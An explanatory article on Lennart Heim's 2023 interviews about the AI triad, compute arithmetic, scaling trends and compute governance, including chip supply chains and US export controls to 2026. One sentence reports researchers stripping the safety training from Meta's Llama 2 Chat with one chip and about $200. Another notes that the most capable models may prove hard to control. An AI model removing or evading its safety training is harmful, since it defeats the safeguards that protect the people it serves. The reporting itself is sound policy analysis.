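# Lennart Heim's 2023 podcast interviews on the AI triad and compute governance

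## What did Heim discuss, and what is the AI triad?

Lennart Heim researches the computing power behind artificial intelligence and what governments can do with it. In spring 2023, when he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, he gave a two-part interview to the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Part one was about the *AI triad*, the three inputs to machine learning: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power for training or running AI models, and the chips that supply it. Part two was about *compute governance*, the use of control over compute, or knowledge of who has it, to steer how people develop and use AI.

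The Future of Life Institute released *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* on 30 March 2023 and *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* on 6 April. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in March, and the institute had just published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than it.

| Part one, 30 March 2023 (48 minutes) | Part two, 6 April 2023 (50 minutes) |
|---|---|
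| 01:00 The AI triad | 00:37 AI risk |
| 06:26 Modern chip production | 03:33 Why focus on compute? |
| 15:54 Forecasting AI with compute | 11:27 Monitoring compute |
| 27:18 Running out of data? | 20:30 Restricting compute |
| 32:37 Three eras of AI training | 26:54 Subsidising compute |
| 37:58 Next chip paradigm | 34:00 Compute as a bottleneck |
| 44:21 AI takeoff speeds | 38:41 US and China |
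| | 42:14 Possible side effects |
| | 46:50 The comparison with nuclear energy |

Forecasting takes up the largest share of part one, more than eleven minutes compared with about five for the triad, and the institute described the whole conversation as being about forecasting AI progress from hardware. It posted both parts with chapter lists but no transcript, so the best record of how Heim argued in those months is a third interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). That interview is more than three hours long and was published with a full transcript on 22 June by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

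The feed of *Hear This Idea*, Moorhouse and Righetti's podcast, has no Heim episode among numbers 32 to 84 (June 2021 to November 2025), although some listeners credit the March and April interview to it. The hosts covered chips, machine-learning trends and AI governance with other guests in spring 2023, which may explain the mix-up.

Heim trained as a computer engineer at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich, and he co-founded Epoch (now Epoch AI), a group that measures trends in machine learning. TYPE III AUDIO's index of his work, *Lennart Heim*, goes back to a four-part series on compute that he began in September 2021. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk to engineers and policy staff in Washington, Heim (2025) traced all his later work to one chart. He had looked at how much compute AI training takes and found it doubling every six months. From GovAI he moved to RAND, the American policy research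 institute, where he led the compute team at its centre on AI and security. He has since left and works in Washington as an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy, and he remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers with Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) as lead authors, makes his case at length.

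### The three inputs

The term "AI triad" comes from Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* in August 2020. Buchanan was writing for officials without technical training, and he summarized the field by saying that machine-learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Separating these three inputs helped his readers because different policies affect each one. A government that wants better algorithms has to attract researchers. Data raises questions of access and privacy. A government can restrict access to computing power by stopping chips at a border, because they are physical goods.

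By 2023 the idea was familiar enough that Wiblin and Harris wrote of "the classic triad". Heim lists the same three as the critical trends for AI in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a Q&A about his work as a forecaster.

Data is what a model learns from, which for a language model is text. Developers count this text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. "Algorithms" is used broadly here to include the model's design, the rule for correcting its mistakes, the filtering of its text, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working at once.

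Every step of a training run, the process that produces a model, uses all three. The model's parameters start as a large set of random numbers. The chips feed the model a batch of text, and it predicts each next token. The training algorithm measures how wrong the predictions were and calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This repeats with new batches for weeks or months. No model can be trained without all three, but a developer who is short of one can often compensate with more of another. This substitution makes forecasting from compute both possible and risky.

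The triad does not include talent, money or electricity, though a laboratory can be short of any of them. They mostly affect AI through the triad, since researchers write the algorithms, money buys compute and electricity powers it. By 2025, Heim was discussing energy at length, and he told a Washington audience that AI needed "many, many gigawatts" that the country did not have.

### How to count the compute in a training run

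The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. (FLOP *per second* is a measure of a chip's speed, and the two are easy to confuse.) For a language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the chips multiply each parameter by a value and add the result to a running sum. Learning from the error takes about four more, because running backwards through the model requires about twice as much arithmetic. The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, which is usually a small share of the total.

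GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own count was 3.14 × 10²³.

An outsider who knows neither N nor D can estimate the same quantity from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. Heim used this second method in the June interview, where he said that a cloud provider can at least see "how many chips for how many hours". He described the runs that worried him as using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, at a cost in the single-digit millions of dollars. The arithmetic supports his figures. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A thousand of them running at 40% of peak for sixty days perform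 about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the GPT-3 figure, and at two dollars per chip-hour they cost just under $3 million.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6 × N × D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 |
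| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

The DeepSeek model in the table has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and only those active parameters require arithmetic. The formula is also most accurate when nearly all the compute goes into learning from a fixed body of text. Since late 2024, laboratories have put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. An estimate based on N and D leaves out the compute used to produce those attempts.

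### Trading one input for another

The last column of the table shows the trade between data and model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. The constant is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grows. For a fixed compute budget, loss was lowest at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, so it was too large for the amount of data OpenAI trained it on.

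Putting GPT-3's numbers into the curve gives a loss of about 2.00. At the better ratio, the same 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.96. According to the curve, OpenAI could have reached 1.96 with the same 300 billion tokens only by using more than twenty times the parameters, and so more than twenty times the compute, and no model of any size gets below 1.94 on that much text. More compute can therefore make up for less data, but the amount needed rises steeply and then without limit. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the curve in 2024 and got different coefficients, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the curve's shape is the same.

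Developers can stretch their data more cheaply by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from fresh text. Developers can also use compute to have one model write training material for the next.

Better algorithms can substitute for compute more readily. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast it had grown. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on standard texts halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

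That reading makes algorithms and compute look more independent than they are. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements behind such estimates one at a time in small models, and most gave modest gains. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the advantage of that switch grows with scale. If they are right, someone with little compute gains much less from new algorithms than the average suggests, and part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress comes from having more chips.

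### The three eras

The chapter on "three eras of AI training" takes its name from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper that Heim wrote with Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch. They estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and looked for breaks in the trend. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, nearly matching the pace of chip improvements. The doubling time dropped to about six months with the arrival of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, they saw a separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, that used ten to a hundred times more compute than other systems of the time. Compute within this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

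The 123 systems were chosen for their influence, and the estimated doubling time depends on which systems are included. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from a much smaller set of systems and a shorter period. The third era was the weakest finding, since it rested on a small number of models. Heim's rule of thumb, a doubling every six months, is better supported. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts the growth at 350 million-fold over thirteen years, or one doubling every five and a half months.

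Chips improved much more slowly than that. Most of the growth after 2010 came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Predicting AI progress from compute therefore largely means predicting spending, and the forecast can fail as easily from investors changing their minds as from engineers running out of ideas.

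### Would the text run out?

In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos, Heim and four colleagues published a forecast called *Will We Run Out of Data?* They projected the growth of training datasets in two ways, from past growth and from the amount of text that future compute budgets would require, and compared both projections with an estimate of all the text and images on the internet. They found that high-quality language data, such as books, news and scientific papers, would probably run out before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050, and images until sometime between 2030 and 2060.

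The first date has passed, and training did not stop. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times the GPT-3 figure, including some text written by other models. The distinction between good and bad text did not hold, because developers learned to filter ordinary web pages until they were about as useful as edited prose. Villalobos, Heim and their co-authors revised the forecast in 2024. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

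The revised date is easy to reproduce. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, model size and data must each double every year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, that gives 22 trillion in 2026 and passes 300 trillion around 2030. The estimate covers only public text, so training could continue after that date on private data, video and the output of reinforcement learning.

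### Where the trends stood in 2025

In 2025, training compute was still following the trend Heim had described. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3 five years earlier, or one doubling every six months. But Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 six months before, because OpenAI got better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

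The performance of AI supercomputers grew a little more slowly than the compute used in training runs, and longer runs made up much of the difference. In his 2025 talk, Heim cited a database he and colleagues had built with Epoch AI, which covers more than 700 AI supercomputers. According to their analysis, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, somewhat faster than Ho and colleagues had measured. He was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that had just alarmed investors by saying it had trained its models on about 2,000 chips. Many concluded that compute no longer mattered. Heim called the result "fairly predictable" and the conclusion wrong. Compute estimates support his view that the result was predictable. DeepSeek-V3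 needed about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 and came out 21 months later, which implies that efficiency improved just under threefold a year. This matches the trend Ho and colleagues had already published, although DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, so the true gain was larger.

Compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency nearly threefold, so what researchers call effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the older methods, grows about elevenfold a year. Heim told Wiblin in June 2023 that compute might keep doubling for a long time but might not do so forever, and that the other factors had grown more slowly.

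The March episode closed with the question of takeoff speed, or how fast AI could go from matching people to far surpassing them. The answer depends partly on whether algorithmic efficiency can rise much faster while the stock of chips grows at its old pace. That might happen if AI systems take over the work of improving algorithms. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute, using data from four leading laboratories. In one version of their model, the two substitute easily. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly substitute at all, and a shortage of chips would hold back even a very large population of AI researchers.

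## Why did Heim think compute was the easiest input to govern?

If a shortage of chips can slow AI research, whoever decides where the chips go has some say in how AI develops. Heim argues that more training compute tends to produce more capable systems, so a government that controls compute has some control over the most capable ones. He also argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms.

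Most safety rules apply to products once people use them. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to need rules of that kind too, but they see two gaps in them. A finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. Even limited use could also cause great harm, for instance if one person with one copy designs a pathogen. They therefore want governments to regulate inputs as well, while the developer still needs thousands of chips.

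### Chips and files

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim said that stealing an algorithm can be as simple as copying and pasting it. Data is bulkier, but anyone can download much of it from the open internet. But a chip is a physical object that someone has to own or rent. Its owner can unplug it, and nobody else can use it while it is running one job at full capacity.

Heim called two of compute's advantages "fundamental features" because people will always be able to count chips and deny others access to them. He called the third, that a handful of companies make the best chips, a "state of affairs" that could change, though he did not expect it to soon.

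Sastry and colleagues turned this into four properties and rated each input on them, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

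Large amounts of compute are detectable because, unlike algorithms, they take up space and power. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can usually see the buildings, though an owner could put one underground, and satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

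Excludability is the ability to stop people from using something. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to compute at any time. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, but failed because the method was published information that people could share freely.

Chips are also easy to measure, since each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Data can be measured by size, but Heim pointed out that a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and researchers have no agreed measure of quality. Algorithms are even harder to quantify, and few people could have predicted how much the transformer would change.

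As for concentrated supply, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Text comes from everyone who writes.

Heim and his co-authors based these ratings on judgement, not measurement. They also concede that they looked only at deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, and that this biases the result. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield restated the case for a wider audience in an article for Lawfare, an American site on law and security. CSER, Belfield's research centre at Cambridge, summarised the message as "compute governance matters because it is feasible". The 2024 paper separates the question of what is feasible from what is desirable, and its co-authors disagreed about which of the policies they describe, if any, would be a good idea.

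### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

By June 2023 Heim expected less of compute governance on its own than he once had. He told Wiblin and Harris that people used to describe it as a regime that would solve the whole problem by itself. He now thought of it as a tool for use with other rules, because someone still has to decide what a developer must do once a training run passes a given size. He described three uses for it, which the 2024 paper calls visibility, allocation and enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's April episode has chapters on monitoring, subsidising and restricting compute, which roughly match those uses in that order. The categories overlap, since export controls, for example, both restrict compute and change who has it.

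Visibility means knowing who could build what. Knowing how many chips someone has puts an upper limit on estimates of the training they can have done. Sastry and colleagues think visibility could calm rivalry between states. They cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure to build more American ones. They add that in some cases openness could make a race worse.

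Allocation means changing who gets compute. Its mildest form is a subsidy. Britain and the United States were planning public computing for academics in 2023, and Heim approved because he wanted some counterpart to the big corporations. A government could also favour particular work, such as defences against cyberattacks, or try to set the pace of the whole field. One idea in the paper is a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most new AI chips at market price and release them in stages, perhaps filling half of each order immediately and holding back the rest for at least six months. This would raise the price of compute and tie up public money in chips that lose value every year. It would also give officials a degree of power over a whole technology that, according to the paper, society rarely entrusts to policymakers.

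Enforcement can happen before training or long after it. Heim imagined requiring a company to have an "AI driver's licence" before a cloud provider rented it enough chips for a very large run. He also wanted the police to have a direct line to cloud providers to shut down a harmful system at once, as they already do with websites that sell drugs. Most AI compute goes into running finished models, so restricting access to compute can also stop models already in use, at least when they run at scale.

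More speculative proposals would build the rules into the chips. A chip might block connections to more than a set number of others, or start a large job only after several parties had signed it, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. As a caution, Heim described Nvidia's attempt to make its gaming chips unattractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia's software detected the way mining reads memory and slowed the chip down. Nvidia then accidentally released a version without the lock, hackers stole its source code in 2022, and users eventually got round the restriction. Restricting AI training would be harder, because Nvidia knew exactly which calculation to detect, while AI training varies far more and keeps changing. A state would also put much more money into breaking the lock than gamers and miners did.

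### Side effects

All three uses give someone more power, and Sastry and colleagues discuss at length what could go wrong. A register of who has which chips would attract spies. Hackers could take over a remote off-switch. Large companies could influence licensing rules to keep out competitors (regulatory capture). Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which was publicly asking for regulation and could afford to comply with it.

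Privacy matters to companies as well as individuals. Netflix runs on Amazon's computers even though Amazon sells a rival video service, and Heim explained that this works because Amazon cannot see what its customers are computing. Rules that made cloud providers look more closely would weaken customers' trust. Heim agreed that some of the mechanisms he described could help build a surveillance state. But he and Wiblin chose to leave civil liberties, the strongest reason not to build these tools, for another conversation, and barely discussed them in an interview that otherwise covers the tools in detail.

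Heim answered most such worries by narrowing what would be governed. Chips are in phones, cars and light bulbs, but he cared only about specialised AI chips used by the thousand in data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. When Wiblin suggested calling the idea "supercomputer regulation" instead, Heim was happy to adopt the name.

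The group covered by a compute rule may not stay small, however. Suppose a rule applies to anyone renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper puts the price of that much compute at no less than $100 million, and its own assumptions about rental prices and chip speed imply about $500 million, far more than a university or start-up could afford. But the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. If that continues, the same run will cost roughly $25 million after a decade, and a rule meant for the largest companies will cover much smaller ones. The paper recommends that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. Raising a threshold spares small developers, but it also ends oversight of models that were worrying enough to regulate when the rule began.

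### Is compute like uranium?

The April episode ended with the question of whether AI would be like nuclear energy, and the 2024 paper has an appendix on the comparison. Uranium ore is widespread, but turning it into weapons material takes large, expensive plants, which inspectors watch. In the analogy, a chip is like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage for compute because some steps in chip-making depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control.

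Chips can be counted, so compute governance partly answers a concern that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison raised in 2023. They wrote that nuclear weapons are physical and countable, whereas AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories, where outsiders can hardly observe it.

Chips differ from uranium in several ways. They give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with a radiation detector. Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many. The nuclear rules also took decades to build, usually in response to a crisis. The most serious difference is that someone with a bomb design still needs uranium, whereas someone with a model's parameters, also called its weights, can skip training and needs only enough chips to use the model. They may also be able to remove its safety training, as researchers did with Meta's downloadable Llama 2 Chat using a single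 chip and about $200.

### What if everyone needs less compute?

Even without leaks, controlling compute becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, which was Wiblin's main doubt. He expected people to be able to train dangerous models on home computers in about ten years.

The rates Heim gave in the interview make this plausible. He said that hardware costs halve every two to two and a half years and that, in image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halves about every year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 2.7 each year. A run that costs $100 million, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had given for GPT-4, would cost about $100,000 after seven years. The cost of training small systems has already fallen faster than this. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

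That example comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who accept the trend and dispute the conclusion. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys more performance (the *performance effect*). The performance effect helps the biggest spenders too.

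Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that cost falls 2.7-fold a year. A laboratory that spends $100 million on a training run will be able to afford it in a little over two years, a company with $1 million in about seven, and an individual with $10,000 in between eleven and twelve. By then, the laboratory's $100 million will buy as much as $10 trillion would have bought at the start, so its models will do things the individual's cannot, and any new danger will have appeared in them first. A regulator who watches only the largest users of compute will therefore still see each danger before it spreads.

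The lead can shrink or grow, though. In this example, someone who spends a hundred times less is always about four and a half years behind. If costs fell tenfold a year, they would be only two years behind. Faster progress in efficiency therefore keeps the leaders in front but gives everyone else less time to prepare. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead.

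Pilz and colleagues say the reply is weaker under some conditions. If performance on a task has a ceiling, developers who are behind can catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more compute adds almost nothing. Some dangerous models may never need much compute, especially in biology. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and used about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The simple version of the model also assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, but they can also use models whose developers publish the weights.

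Such *open-weight* models allow a rough test of the prediction that leaders stay ahead. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models were still some months behind, so the prediction has held. But the lead is short, because well-funded companies train these models and then give them away. It has little to do with individuals slowly becoming able to afford their own training runs. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run open models about as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier.

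Followers can also learn from the leaders. Heim mentioned Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers made cheaply in 2023 by training an existing model on the answers of a stronger one. He thought such methods make it easier to approach a leading system than to overtake it. This means that a rule on large training runs can still cover most developers of powerful models, open or closed, but it has to take effect before the weights are public. After that, compute limits only how many copies someone can run.

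### What has to come afterwards

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years," and he hoped it might buy decades. In their introduction to the interview, Wiblin and Harris said they thought it would have to be replaced by governments and the police using better AI than criminals and terrorists have to defend everyone else. These systems would act within microseconds, too fast for people to take part in the decisions. Both men found this prospect more frightening than reassuring.

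In the conversation itself, Heim was less definite. He said the defence might turn out to be more manual than Wiblin imagined, and he had a hard time giving exact answers. He took some comfort in most people not wanting to do terrible things, even where they can easily buy a gun. He also wanted the monitoring of data centres to continue, because defenders would still benefit from knowing where the largest concentrations of chips were.

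The paper with Pilz and Brown gives more specific ways to use the time. Developers would test each leading model for dangerous abilities and report them to governments before others could reproduce them. Companies could use their strongest models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker ones did. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that knowing how to make a pathogen would not be enough to make one.

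This works only where defence can keep up. A better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly worse model designed. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability itself, if necessary by halting some lines of research. They also warn that if the most capable models turn out to be hard to control, defenders may not be able to use them for protection, while falling costs keep increasing the number of people who could build such models.

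## Who makes AI chips, and what have export controls achieved?

Compute governance can gain more time if fewer companies can make AI chips. In his interviews with Wiblin and Harris, Heim divided chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factories. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of all AI computing power. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves made up much of the rest. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival, and Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer.

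Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which Heim thought had about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel are the other important manufacturers. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon, and it needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest patterns. Heim said a stolen machine would be of little use because ASML's engineers keep each one running inside the customer's factory, and only a handful of people know how.

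An AI chip also needs very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. TSMC or a specialist firm then packages the processor and memory together. Nvidia sells the finished chips, mostly to companies that run large data centres.

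A government can step in at any of these points. A ban on selling finished chips takes effect quickly but works only until the buyer finds another supplier. A ban on selling the machines that make them takes years to have much effect but is harder to get around. Heim thought a country had to ban both, since cutting off chips achieves little if the other side can make its own.

Neither ASML nor TSMC is American, but American companies supply software and lasers for ASML's machines. The United States also claims authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, still judged that the controls could work only if Japan and the Netherlands joined, because their companies make the leading chipmaking tools. Both countries later adopted similar rules. The Dutch government had already spent years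 holding up ASML's application to sell EUV machines to China.

### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. This rule was in force when Heim gave his interviews. One aim, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, was to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips.

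Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the government had been open about its reasons for the export controls. It cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, the use of image recognition against the Uyghurs, and military uses of AI. Heim said many people wrongly took military uses to mean chips inside weapons. A data-centre chip would drain a tank's battery almost at once, and the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine. Armed forces might instead use data-centre chips in a supercomputer for heavy calculation, such as working out a missile's path.

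The rule covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds. The first was for speed, using a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. BIS set the second threshold, for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second. Fast links are typical of data-centre chips, which constantly share results during training.

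The rule covered chipmaking equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced memory or processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer. It also covered parts for supercomputers, which it defined by how much computing power they fit into a given space. Heim pointed out that a builder could evade this limit by spreading the machines out.

Nvidia soon got around the chip thresholds by selling the A800 and H800 in China. These chips kept the speed of the A100 and H100 but had their links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that the slower links made training 10% to 30% less efficient, which he thought a determined laboratory would accept. He wanted a penalty of at least tenfold. BIS also found that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

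In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence. To stop companies from combining many smaller chips, BIS also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
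| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision. Its TPP was just below 2,400, the level at which exporters had to start notifying the government before selling some weaker chips. The H20 was slow for training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models, which is called inference.

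Heim had explained why the first rule did not rely on speed alone. A fixed speed limit would catch gaming chips straight away and, within about five years, ordinary laptops. The first prediction came true at once, when Nvidia had to make a slower version of its best gaming card for China. But he thought a fixed limit also had an advantage the 2022 rule lacked, because it becomes more restrictive every year unless the government raises it. If the best chips double in speed four times, a buyer limited to the old ones needs sixteen times as many to keep up, while everyone else is also building bigger clusters.

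### From a worldwide rule to sales by licence

BIS expanded the controls again in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for China and others under an American arms embargo. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. For the next eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

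The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell it there for 15% of the revenue. Earlier governments had never bargained with export controls, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. In December 2025 the administration agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% share. FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the other American chips then allowed into China, and well ahead of any Chinese chip (FDD 2026).

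The revenue share may not be legal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal statute bars BIS from charging for licences.

In January 2026, BIS required applicants to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that members of Congress from the president's party objected, including Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

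Mast later used a power in export law to publish the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four companies as having links to the Chinese military.

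EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", and the records don't show how many chips arrived. If all 879,000 were H200s, which compute as fast as H100s, they would provide roughly as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips this year and rates its recent models at between half and three-quarters of an H100, so that output would equal 750,000 to 1.1 million H100s.

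### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have had other ways to get American computing power, the simplest of which was to rent it. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that was barred from buying certain chips could therefore legally train a model by renting those chips in Malaysia.

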